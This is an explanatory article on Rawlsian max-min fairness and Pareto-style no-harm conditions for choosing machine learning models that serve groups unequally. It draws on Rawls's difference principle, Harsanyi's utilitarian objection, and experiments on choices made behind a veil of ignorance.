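# Rawlsian max-min fairness and the no-harm (Pareto) principle in machine learning

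## How a model can serve some groups worse than others

Under max-min fairness, developers compare machine learning models by how well each one works for the group it serves worst, and choose the model with the best result. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Researchers often combine it with the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which counts a change as an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. Applied to models, this leads to a no-harm condition, under which a developer may make a model worse for one group only if a worse-off group gains. Both principles respond to a side effect of ordinary training, which is that a model can serve some groups worse than others.

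### What an average leaves out

A model is a function that turns an input, such as a voice recording or a loan application, into a prediction. To train one, a developer collects examples with known answers and chooses a *loss*, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A computer then searches for the version of the function with the lowest average loss over all the examples. This standard method is called *empirical risk minimisation*.

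Now let the users fall into groups. The *group risk* of a model $h$ for a group $s$, or $R_s(h)$, is the average loss the model causes for members of that group. With the right-or-wrong loss it is simply the group's error rate. If $\pi_s$ is the share of the data that comes from group $s$, ordinary training minimises

$$R(h) = \sum_s \pi_s R_s(h).$$

A model's average error rate weights each group by its share of the data. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point in a group that supplies 70% of the data lowers the average by 0.7 points, while the same cut in a group that supplies 10% lowers it by 0.1. The typical result is a low average risk but a high risk for some small group, which Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call *representation disparity* in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their leading example is a speech recogniser that does well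 overall but badly on minority accents.

If the same inputs have the same right answers in every group, a model that fits the majority also fits the minority, however small the minority's share of the data. When the right answers differ between groups, a single model has to compromise. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) derived this compromise for two standard losses, assuming unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model. For each input, the model with the lowest average loss returns a weighted average of the answers that would be right for each group. A group's weight is proportional to its share of the data multiplied by how common that input is among its members.

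Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%, and a certain input is equally common in both. People with this input have an 80% chance of repaying a loan if they are in the large group and a 20% chance if they are in the small one. A model that can't distinguish the groups predicts 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, which is 6 points off for the large group and 54 points off for the small one. If the inputs also identify each person's group, the model can make a separate prediction for each group. It may still be less accurate for one group if that group's outcomes vary more in ways no model can predict.

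Current systems serve some groups much worse than others. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognisers on about 26,500 recordings of people in the United States. The speakers all read from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not explain differences in error. All nine recognisers had their highest word error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate one had an error rate of 4.7% overall, 2.8% for White speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. All nine did well on a common benchmark of audiobook readings, which has no demographic labels, with error rates of roughly 1.5% to 3.5%. The study does not prove that small shares of training data caused the gap, because the recognisers differ in both design and training data and the study could not fully separate their effects.

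Language models, the systems behind chatbots, show a milder disparity between fluent and less fluent prompts. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese prompts into English at varying levels of fluency and gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 models. A one-point rise in an aspect of fluency such as vocabulary or organisation, on a four-point scale, raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Another language model graded the responses, and its scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.55), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

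A model sometimes scores higher on a small group than on a large one. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model that predicts which patients will still be using opioids long after surgery. The model scored substantially higher for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than for White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics. A group's measured accuracy depends partly on which of its members are in the data set and how hard their outcomes are to predict. This is a reason to measure a model's performance on each group rather than infer it from the group's size.

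Poor service can also make a group smaller. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service with two groups that start out equal in number and in accuracy, and whose members quit at a rate equal to the model's error rate for them. When one group shrinks slightly by chance, the next round of training favours the other a little, only because the larger group counts for more in the average error. More people then leave the smaller group, and after 500 rounds almost none of its members remain.

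### Three aims and five models

How well a model $h$ serves a group $s$ is usually called *model utility*, $U_s(h)$, and higher is better. Most work in the field defines it as accuracy or the negative of group risk, though people may care about more than whether a prediction was right.

In this example, the developer can choose among five trained models, and the users fall into three groups. The figures are invented and give the percentage of correct predictions.

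| | Group A (70% of users) | Group B (20%) | Group C (10%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 94 | 86 | 70 | 90.0 | 70 |
| Model 2 | 88 | 84 | 78 | 86.2 | 78 |
| Model 3 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76.0 | 76 |
| Model 4 | 86 | 80 | 78 | 84.0 | 78 |
| Model 5 | 92 | 80 | 78 | 88.2 | 78 |

A developer who wants the highest average accuracy picks Model 1. Ordinary training has the same aim, which gives group C little weight in this example. Group C's accuracy under Model 1 could drop from 70% to 53% and the average would still be 88.3%, slightly above Model 5's. But the average does reflect the total number of mistakes. Among 1,000 users, Model 1 makes 100 mistakes and Model 2 makes 138. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 means 8 fewer mistakes for group C and 46 more for groups A and B.

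A developer who wants equal rates picks Model 3, the only one with the same accuracy for everyone. A *parity measure* is any fairness measure that asks for some rate to be equal across groups, and the rate need not be accuracy. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, sorts the common ones, for models that feed a yes-or-no decision, into three families:

- demographic parity asks for the same rate of positive decisions in every group;
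- equalized odds asks for the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, so that people who would repay a loan, for instance, have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, and so do people who would not;
- sufficiency asks that a positive decision be correct equally often in every group, and likewise a negative one.

Several theorems show that these demands often conflict, so "equal treatment" by a model covers several different targets. The table uses equal accuracy, which is the easiest to follow.

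The remaining aim is to make the worst case as good as possible. The developer looks only at the last column and finds the highest number, 78, which models 2, 4 and 5 all have.

### Dominance and efficiency

We can compare some models in the table without a theory of fairness. Model 2 is better than Model 3 for every group (88, 84 and 78, against 76 for each group in Model 3). The only reason to prefer Model 3 is its equality, and that preference is open to the objection that it levels down. Model 2 also beats Model 4 for groups A and B and ties with it for group C.

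One model *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. In symbols, $h'$ dominates $h$ if

$$U_s(h') \ge U_s(h) \text{ for every group } s, \text{ and } U_s(h') > U_s(h) \text{ for at least one.}$$

Martinez and colleagues define dominance in terms of group risk, which reverses the inequalities. A model is *Pareto efficient* if no other available model dominates it. Models 2 and 5 both dominate Models 3 and 4, so neither 3 nor 4 is efficient. Models 1, 2 and 5 are efficient because each is more accurate than each of the other two for at least one group. Model 1 has the highest accuracy for groups A and B, Model 2 beats Model 1 for C and Model 5 for B, and Model 5 beats Model 1 for C and Model 2 for A.

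Model 1 is efficient because it has the highest average. If another model were at least as good for every group and better for one, its average would be higher. Martinez and colleagues note that the same holds for any weighted average in which every group's weight is above zero. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives a short proof that any model whose group risks differ from those of the average-minimiser, which ordinary training would produce if perfectly executed, is worse for at least one group. Efficiency can't settle whether making that group worse off is justified, because it only rules out models that could be improved for one group without harming another.

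Those results concern the model that exactly minimises the average among the models on offer. Real training only approximates that minimiser, so a real model can leave room for improvement for every group. In the speech study, the most accurate of the nine recognisers, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had the lowest error for each of the seven ethnic groups, so it dominates the other eight. Its error for its worst group was 3.03 times its error for its best. Wav2Vec2-large came closest to parity by this ratio, at 1.58, but it had the highest error of the nine for every group and got 41.6% of words wrong for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call this "low-accuracy parity", and it is a real and more severe example of the problem with Model 3.

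### The formal definition

The definition of max-min fairness in machine learning puts the best-worst-case aim in symbols. In the version that Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, give, a model $h^*$ satisfies it if

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \min_{s \in S} \; U_s(h),$$

where $H$ is the set of available models and $S$ the set of groups. The formula reads from the inside out. For each model, find the group with the lowest utility, then choose the model for which that lowest figure is highest. Stated in losses, the rule becomes minimax: choose the model whose largest group risk is smallest.

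The two versions agree when utility is exactly the negative of group risk. They can differ when a developer cares about accuracy but trains on a smoother loss instead, which is common because accuracy is hard to optimise directly. The model with the lowest worst-group loss may then not have the highest worst-group accuracy.

The rule is named after Rawls, who argued that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Hashimoto and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning by treating predictive accuracy as a resource to divide among groups.

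Max-min fairness follows Rawls only in part, because each $U_s(h)$ is an average over the members of a group. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes the result as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. Group C's 78% under Model 2 may include people for whom the model almost always fails, and max-min fairness over A, B and C would not account for them. Some authors use the same name for a rule about individuals. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a way of randomly allocating outcomes is maxmin-fair if nobody's chance of a good outcome can rise without lowering the chance of someone who is no better off. The group version is the standard one for trained models.

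The formula can also produce ties. Models 2, 4 and 5 all satisfy it, even though Model 4 is dominated. Martinez and colleagues apply the minimax rule only to Pareto-efficient models, which leaves Models 2 and 5. The rule can't decide between those two because the worst-off group, C, gets 78% from either, and they differ only in whether group A or group B does better. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that with more than two groups there may be many such ties, among models that treat the other groups very differently.

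On a separate set of recordings, which Ginjala and colleagues sorted by accent, the speech recognisers Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Canary-Qwen-2.5B each had an error rate of 8.0% for African accents, the highest rate for any accent group with either model. Canary did better on Indian, Australian and English accents, and Qwen3 did better on Canadian ones.

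## Rawls's difference principle and the case for maximin

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) proposed principles for the design of a society's main institutions. One of these, the difference principle, concerns the worst-off. Rawls argued roughly that people who know nothing about their own future should prepare for the worst, and many readers take this to be his case for the difference principle. But he came to think that this argument mainly supports equal liberties, and he rested the difference principle on other grounds.

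### The original position

Rawls asks what principles people would agree on if they did not know how those principles would affect them. He calls this imagined situation the *original position* and the people in it the parties. They decide once and for all what will count as just in their society, from behind a *veil of ignorance*. *A Theory of Justice* says that none of them knows their class, social status or natural abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they also do not know their religion or their other ideas about what makes a life good. They do know general facts about economics and human psychology.

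The original position is a thought experiment, and the parties' ignorance about themselves is meant to make their choice impartial. People who don't know their own race, for example, can't tell whether a rule favouring one race would help or hurt them. Rawls concludes that explicitly racist principles would be irrational in the original position as well as unjust. He assumes that the parties want to do well for themselves, take no interest in how others fare and feel no envy, but they have to consider everyone's good because each of them could turn out to be anyone.

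The parties compare principles from a short list, which includes the utilitarian principle that institutions should produce the highest average well-being. Rawls argues that they would choose these instead:

- Everyone has the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of speech and the right to vote.
- Jobs and public offices are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that equally talented and motivated people have the same prospects whatever class they were born into.
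- Social and economic inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This is the *difference principle*.

Rawls's first principle of justice covers liberty, and his second covers both fair opportunity and the difference principle. Liberty takes priority, followed by fair opportunity and then the difference principle. Suppose a government could raise the incomes of the poorest citizens by taking away their right to vote. The difference principle alone might favour the exchange, but the priority of liberty forbids it. Rawls allows liberty to be restricted only in societies whose circumstances do not yet allow equal liberties, and only as far as the restriction helps to bring those liberties about.

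Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their share of *primary goods* rather than by their happiness. Primary goods are things that people have reason to want whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities, the powers that come with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Where liberties and opportunities are already equal, differences in income, wealth and authority mainly determine who is least advantaged. Rawls compares the lifetime prospects of typical members of different social positions, so Shenoy and Martin state the principle for a society divided into economic classes, with a representative person for each.

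The principles apply to what Rawls calls the *basic structure*, a society's main political, social and economic institutions and how they work together. It includes the constitution, the system of property and the organisation of the economy. These institutions shape people's lives from birth, and people can escape them only by leaving the country, which usually means giving up the language and culture they grew up in. Rawls did not design his principles to govern the internal affairs of associations such as churches and universities, which members can leave much more easily. It is therefore open to dispute whether a single algorithm is part of the basic structure.

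The following invented figures show how the difference principle works. A society with three classes of equal size can choose among four economic systems, all with equal liberties and fair opportunity. The table gives the yearly income of a typical member of each class under each system, in thousands of dollars. Income stands in for the full list of primary goods.

| | Lowest class | Middle class | Highest class | Average |
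|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| System 2 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| System 3 | 26 | 50 | 80 | 52 |
| System 4 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

The difference principle selects System 2, where the lowest class has 30. The highest class earns twice as much as the lowest, but the principle permits this large inequality because every more equal option would leave the lowest class poorer. The principle of average income selects System 4.

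### Two rules that look alike

The difference principle resembles the *maximin rule* from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. The rule is to pick the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Rawls illustrates it with the gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars, from three decisions under three possible circumstances.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
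|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Someone who follows the maximin rule chooses Decision 3, because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the other decisions could lose $700 or $800. If all three circumstances are equally likely, Decision 3 also has the highest expected gain, about $633. But if Circumstance 3 has an 80% chance and the others 10% each, Decision 2 has an expected gain of $1,110 and Decision 3 only $750. Someone who follows the maximin rule still chooses Decision 3, because the rule doesn't take probabilities into account.

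The maximin rule and the difference principle both pick the row with the highest minimum, but the columns have different meanings. In Rawls's table of decisions, one person will receive only one of the three amounts, so the maximin rule is about how much risk to take. In the table of economic systems, different people receive each of the three incomes, so the difference principle is about how much some people may have when others have less.

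The veil of ignorance makes it easy to confuse maximin as a rule for distribution with maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. A party who might turn out to be anyone sees the three classes as three possible outcomes, so choosing a distribution looks like a gamble. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called these rules "two very different things" and set out to defend the first without using the second. He later wrote that failing to explain this had been a serious fault in *A Theory of Justice*.

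The distinction also matters in machine learning. A developer who compares error rates for known groups faces a question of distribution. The developer may know exactly how many people are in each group and how often the model fails them. In that case there is no uncertainty to justify a cautious rule, so an argument for favouring the worst-served group has to be about what the developer owes to its members.

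### The argument from uncertainty

Rawls never recommended the maximin rule for decisions in general. *A Theory of Justice* already describes it as unsuitable for most choices under uncertainty. His argument is that the original position is a special case, and it has three premises:

1. Under certain conditions, it is rational to follow the maximin rule when choosing principles for the basic structure.
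2. The original position meets those conditions.
3. Parties who follow the rule there will choose Rawls's principles over the principle of average utility.

If all three are true, the parties will choose Rawls's principles. He took the conditions from the economist William Fellner:

- The choosers have no reliable way to estimate how likely the various outcomes are.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that they can be sure of.
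- The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the parties lack reliable probabilities because they know so little about their society. They know that its conditions are good enough for a democracy, but they can't infer from this whether its people have the political will to create one, which depends on history, religion and culture.

The guaranteed minimum is the position of the least advantaged in a society that follows Rawls's principles. They have the same liberties as everyone else, fair opportunities and the largest share of income that any arrangement could give the lowest position. Rawls thinks this is good enough that the parties would not risk it for the chance of more. He spends much of his book trying to show that such a society would work well, and the argument depends on that claim.

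The unacceptable outcomes are losses of liberty. If a large majority would benefit from restricting the religion of a small minority, the principle of average utility could permit or even require the restriction. A party who accepted that principle would risk belonging to the minority, and someone who takes their deepest religious and moral convictions seriously would not gamble with them. Utilitarians reply that, given how people and societies work, oppression almost never produces the most well-being. Rawls answers that the parties would rather secure their liberties directly than let them depend on a calculation that might be wrong.

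In his later work, Rawls relied mainly on the satisfactory minimum and the unacceptable alternatives, and little on the missing probabilities. He also divided the case for his principles into two comparisons. In one, the parties choose between his principles as a package and the principle of average utility alone. He considered maximin reasoning decisive here because basic liberties are at stake.

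In the other comparison, both options already include equal liberties and fair opportunity. The parties decide only whether to regulate the remaining inequalities by the difference principle or by average utility with a guaranteed social minimum. Neither option allows the unacceptable outcomes, so maximin reasoning gives the difference principle little support, and Rawls did not use it there. He said the case for the difference principle rested on a more delicate balance of reasons.

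This limits how far the argument from uncertainty supports max-min fairness in machine learning. The argument could support a guarantee against disastrous outcomes for a group, such as wrongful arrests caused by a model. But it gives no clear reason to prefer 78% accuracy for the worst-served group to 76% when both are adequate and the increase would make other groups worse off.

### Harsanyi's objection

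The economist John Harsanyi used a version of the original position before Rawls, in papers of 1953 and 1955, and drew a utilitarian conclusion from it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) accepted Rawls's thought experiment but argued that maximin was the wrong decision rule to use in it.

Harsanyi's best-known example is a choice between two jobs. One is tedious and badly paid, but it is in New York, where you live. The other is well paid and very interesting, but it is in Chicago, and to take it you must fly there the next day, with a tiny chance that the plane will crash. The worst outcome of choosing New York is a dull job, and the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, so maximin requires you to stay in New York however small the risk and however much you want to go. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street, drive over a bridge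 or get married. Harsanyi objects that the rule makes a decision depend entirely on the worst case, even when that case is extremely unlikely.

In his own model, the chooser has the same chance of turning out to be each of the $n$ members of society and picks the arrangement with the highest expected utility. If $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n$ are the members' levels of well-being, that expectation is

$$\frac{1}{n}u_1 + \frac{1}{n}u_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{n}u_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

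which is the society's average utility. A rational and impartial person therefore chooses as a utilitarian would.

The same reasoning supports ordinary training. Suppose you are equally likely to be any of a model's users, and the model will make one prediction about you. Your chance of a correct prediction is the model's average accuracy. Your best choice is therefore the model with the highest average, even if it serves a small group badly, because you are unlikely to be in that group. Risk aversion makes no difference as long as a mistake is equally bad for everyone, since the prediction can only be right or wrong. It could make a difference for a product that people use every day, such as a speech recogniser, where one person has a 3% error rate and another has a 9% one.

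Harsanyi also denied that the parties could avoid probabilities by refusing to estimate them. Suppose you can choose one of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if you had at least an even chance of winning that bet. Likewise, someone who follows the maximin rule acts as if the worst case were nearly certain, and Harsanyi saw no justification for such a belief.

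The everyday examples are weaker objections to Rawls than Harsanyi supposed. Rawls agreed that following the maximin rule in general would be irrational. The choice between the jobs meets only his condition that the risky option has a terrible outcome. It fails the others because you know that crashes are very rare, and because the job in New York is bad enough that you have good reason to want more. Crossing the street fails them in the same way.

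The argument about probabilities is harder to answer. Rawls replied that a probability should have some basis in evidence, especially when the chooser must justify the decision to other people. A person's election bets can reveal an implied probability without showing that the person has any grounds for it, or that anyone else should accept its consequences. But Harsanyi also had a justification for equal chances that needs no evidence. They can express the moral principle that everyone's interests count equally, in which case the $1/n$ in his formula is the weight each person deserves rather than a prediction.

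Even if the parties have no probabilities, it doesn't follow that they should use the maximin rule. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard criteria for choosing in complete ignorance, and they disagree about the four economic systems above if we treat income as the measure of well-being:

- The principle of insufficient reason treats all outcomes as equally likely, so it favours System 4, which has the highest average.
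- Wald's maximin criterion favours System 2.
- Savage's minimax regret minimises the largest gap between what you get and what you could have had with another choice. It favours System 4, whose largest gap is 10, against 40 for System 2.
- Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. It favours System 2 only if the best outcome has a weight below one sixth.

Rawls therefore needs his other conditions, the satisfactory minimum and the unacceptable alternatives, to single out maximin. Those conditions are judgements about what matters in a life, which a theory of rational choice does not supply.

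The two views can also recommend the same policy. Rawls accepted that very risk-averse people who maximise expected utility would give extra weight to the worst positions. How much extra depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. In the table of economic systems, Harsanyi's chooser picks System 4 if an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, System 3 if it is worth four times as much, and System 2, the same as under the difference principle, if it is worth eight times as much. Rawls suggested that the results might often be so close that the simplicity of his principle would be reason enough to choose it. Harsanyi thought that maximin could serve as an approximation in studies of taxation, where it has the advantage of needing less information about people's utilities.

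Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about cases where the results differ, especially about whether a small gain for the worst-off could justify large losses for everyone else. In his 1974 paper, Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this defence inept. He pointed out that his medical examples apply equally to a national health policy affecting hundreds of thousands of people, and he asked how many people it could take for the principles of morality to change. This is a convincing objection to a rule about size. Rawls has a better reply in the idea of the basic structure, which picks out institutions by their role in people's lives and not by the number of people involved, though a national health policy could well be part of that structure.

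Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals rather than decision theory. Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances reflects an ideal of impersonality, in which each person's well-being is one term in a sum. Rawls's refusal to use probabilities reflects ideals of autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. If Moehler is right, neither thought experiment can prove its conclusion to someone who rejects the ideal behind it, and the case for the difference principle has to rest on a direct argument about what people owe one another.

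### Reciprocity, commitment and stability

In Rawls's argument from reciprocity, the parties in the original position first consider an equal division (System 1 in the table), because none of them has a reason to accept less than an equal share or can reasonably expect more. They then notice that some inequalities would make everyone richer, for instance by paying for training or encouraging people to take on difficult work. Since they feel no envy, they have no reason to refuse these inequalities. But those who gain least from an inequality have, in Rawls's words, "so to speak, a veto". They would use it against System 4, where the lowest class has 20 instead of the 25 it would have under equality.

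The difference principle requires more than the veto. If reciprocity means only that everyone gains compared with equal division, Systems 2 and 3 both satisfy it, and System 3 has the higher average. Rawls also needs those who have gained more to be able to justify their share to those who have gained least. Under System 3, the highest class has 80 and the lowest has 26. A member of the lowest class can object that they would have 30 under System 2, and that everyone else would still have more than the lowest class. Under System 2, the highest class can object that it has 60 and could have had 80, but it would be asking people who already have less to give up some of what they have.

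Whether this settles the matter depends on how much the size of a loss should count. Moving from System 2 to System 3 takes 4 units from each member of the lowest class and gives 20 to each member of the highest class. A utilitarian will say that the highest class has the stronger complaint if those 20 units do more good than the 4. A defender of reciprocity will say that people's relative positions matter as well as the amounts, because the richer group already benefits from the cooperation of the poorer one. The equal starting point also needs a defence. Someone who believes people are entitled to whatever they can earn in a free market will not accept that the better-off must justify every departure from equality.

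Rawls's next argument is from what he calls the *strains of commitment*. The agreement binds the parties for life, so they must be able to promise in good faith that they will keep it. Unlike a gambler, they can't accept a bet and then try to recover from the loss. Someone who agreed to the principle of utility and then found that it left them without religious freedom would have no excuse for going back on the agreement, because they knew this could happen. Rawls concludes that the parties should not agree to principles they might be unable to live by.

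This argument works best for the basic liberties. It applies less clearly to the difference principle, because a person who is somewhat poorer under System 3 than under System 2 might accept this without great difficulty. Harsanyi objected that if our ancestors had really made such an agreement, anyone except the worst-off could complain that their ancestor gave too much priority to a position they do not occupy. Rawls would say that the worst-off have the stronger complaint, because it is harder to accept a worse life so that luckier people can have even more than to accept a smaller advantage over people who have less.

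Rawls calls a conception of justice stable if people who grow up under it come to support it willingly. He expects people to support institutions that visibly work for their good, and under the difference principle even the lowest class can see that the inequalities benefit its members. A utilitarian society is more demanding, since people may have to accept a loss out of concern for the larger gains of others. Rawls also sees a benefit in publicly declaring that equal liberty does not depend on utilitarian calculation, even if that calculation would always favour it.

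Harsanyi doubted that citizens are as public-spirited as Rawls's theory of stability requires. He thought that a healthy society needs a balance of selfish and unselfish motives, partly because people know their own interests best. He wrote that steelworkers who press for higher wages at least know what they are talking about, while distant benevolent millionaires who fight on their behalf might not. This doubt about Rawls's ideal society is reasonable, but it doesn't favour utilitarianism. If most people are moved largely by self-interest, the fact that others have 100 gives the lowest class in System 4 little reason to be content with 20. The highest class in System 2 also has a motive to campaign for System 4. Rawls did not have the evidence about real societies to settle which of these would cause more trouble.

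Together these arguments seriously support the difference principle, but they do not show that it beats every alternative. Its closest competitor, which Rawls himself named, secures equal liberties and a decent minimum for everyone and then aims for the highest average.

### What people choose behind a veil

Experimenters have tried to recreate the veil of ignorance in the laboratory. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they drew from Rawls: that people behind the veil would agree unanimously, and that they would agree on the difference principle. Small groups discussed several rules for distributing income and tried to agree on one, without knowing which income each member would receive. The experimenters then assigned participants to income classes at random and paid them according to their class and the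 rule they had chosen.

The groups reached agreement, but they did not choose the difference principle. Most preferred to maximise average income subject to a guaranteed floor, which is very close to the competitor that Rawls named. The level of the floor affects which system is chosen. In the table of economic systems, a floor of 20 allows System 4, a floor of 25 leads to System 3, and a floor of 28 leads to System 2. A group that sets its floor high enough chooses the same system as a group that follows the difference principle.

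In later experiments, individuals chose distributions of money, and few followed a strict maximin rule. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch compared choices people made behind a veil with choices they made when they knew their position. According to the abstract in National Affairs' *All's fair*, people chose more equal distributions behind the veil, but only 13.7% acted as maximin would require. The share was 9% in an experiment by Traub and colleagues (2005). Schildberg-Hörisch also found that many participants wanted more equality than they needed as insurance for themselves. A preference for equality behind the veil therefore reflects more than fear of ending up at the bottom, and a person who takes risks readily may still choose maximin because it seems fair.

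Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the experiment to artificial intelligence in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members had unequal starting positions. The assistant could prioritize the worst-off member or try to maximize the group's total. People who did not know their own position chose to prioritize the worst-off more often than people who did. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference. Those who chose without knowing their position were also more likely to mention fairness when explaining their choice, and more likely to keep to it after they learned their position, even when another choice would have served them better.

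These results are more compatible with the earlier ones than they may seem, because the studies offered different choices. Weidinger and colleagues had people choose between helping the worst-off and maximising the total, with no option to guarantee a floor and then raise the average. When Frohlich and colleagues offered that option, most groups took it. Together, the studies suggest that people care more about the worst-off when they don't know their own position, but rarely care only about the worst-off.

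The experiments are weak tests of Rawls's argument from uncertainty. Participants played for modest sums and risked only earning a little less, not losing a basic liberty such as freedom of religion. Rawls thought the maximin rule was a poor guide in such situations, so participants who ignore it there do not contradict his theory. The experiments have some bearing on the choice between the difference principle and a principle that combines a guaranteed minimum with a high average, because the stakes in that comparison are economic and Rawls did not use the maximin rule to make it.

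Popularity behind a veil doesn't make a principle just, although some of the experimenters believe that this kind of research can lead to cumulative progress in ethics. Even if every participant chose System 4, a member of its lowest class could still ask why other people's willingness to gamble should bind them. Experiments are more useful for testing the factual claims in Rawls's arguments. The strains of commitment and the argument from stability both depend on whether people will keep supporting a principle once they know what they lose under it. Weidinger and colleagues found some evidence that choosing a principle behind a veil helps people keep supporting it, though over one further round of a game and not over a lifetime.

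## What "no harm" means, and compared with what

Researchers use "no harm" and similar phrases for at least four different conditions on replacing one model with another:

- *Efficiency*: the new model is Pareto efficient.
- *The no-harm condition*: a group loses only if a worse-off group gains.
- *The baseline guarantee*: no group does worse than under some reference model.
- *The average guarantee*: average accuracy does not fall.

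The table applies them to changes among the five invented models, with the accuracy for groups A, B and C in brackets. For the two guarantees, the reference is the model the developer starts from.

| Change | Efficiency | No-harm condition | Baseline guarantee | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (94, 86, 70) to Model 2 (88, 84, 78) | Met | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Model 1 (94, 86, 70) to Model 3 (76, 76, 76) | Broken | Met | Broken | Broken |
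| Model 2 (88, 84, 78) to Model 5 (92, 80, 78) | Met | Broken | Broken | Met |
| Model 3 (76, 76, 76) to Model 4 (86, 80, 78) | Broken | Met | Met | Met |
| Model 4 (86, 80, 78) to Model 5 (92, 80, 78) | Met | Met | Met | Met |

A change that meets the baseline guarantee also meets the no-harm condition and the average guarantee, because no group loses. Otherwise, meeting one of the conditions does not guarantee meeting any other.

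### Efficiency, or "no unnecessary harm"

Martinez and colleagues say that a Pareto-efficient model does no unnecessary harm. Models 1, 2 and 5 meet this standard. Under it, group C has no grounds to object to Model 1, even though Models 2, 4 and 5 would all raise the group's accuracy from 70% to 78%.

The idea first appeared in a healthcare paper, *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2019), which chose the efficient model with the smallest gap in risk between groups. A year later, the same researchers instead chose the efficient model with the lowest worst-group risk. The two rules agree when there are two groups but can differ when there are three. Suppose a sixth model has accuracies of 79, 85 and 76. It is efficient because it is better for group B than Models 2 and 5 and better for group C than Model 1. Its gap of 9 points is smaller than Model 2's gap of 10, so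 the earlier rule selects it. But compared with Model 2, it lowers accuracy by 9 points for group A and 2 points for group C to raise it by 1 point for group B.

An efficient model can still impose large losses on some groups. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* used clinical notes from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would die, and divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they died. An ordinarily trained model predicted the outcome correctly for 97.9% of the older white patients who survived and 23.4% of those who died. With a model trained to be efficient and to have a small gap between groups, these figures were 74.6% and 72.5%. Accuracy fell by 15 to 27 percentage points for all four groups of survivors, who made up 88.6% of the data, and rose by about 50 points for all four groups of patients who died.

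No patient knows at the time of the prediction which outcome group they belong to, so the change is less like a sacrifice by one set of people for another. The new model gives each patient a lower risk of a missed warning and a higher risk of a false alarm. The losses would be harder to justify if they fell on a group that people could identify in advance, such as an ethnic group.

### A loss only for the sake of a worse-off group

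The no-harm condition follows the reasoning behind the difference principle, which allows a society to ask people who have more to accept less for the sake of people who have less, but not the reverse. Let $u_i$ be the utility of group $i$ under the old model and $v_i$ its utility under the new one. The change meets the condition if

$$\text{for every } i \text{ with } v_i < u_i, \text{ there is a } j \text{ with } u_j < u_i \text{ and } v_j > u_j.$$

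In the move from Model 1 to Model 2, group A loses 6 points and group B loses 2. Group C starts below both and gains 8, so the change meets the condition.

The move from Model 2 to Model 5 breaks the condition. Group B falls from 84% to 80%, and the only group that started below B is C, which stays at 78%. Group A gains, although it was already the best served. Both models are efficient and have the same worst-group accuracy, so neither efficiency nor maximin rules out the move. The reverse move meets the condition because A loses and B, which was worse off, gains. Every change that leximin counts as an improvement meets the condition in the same way.

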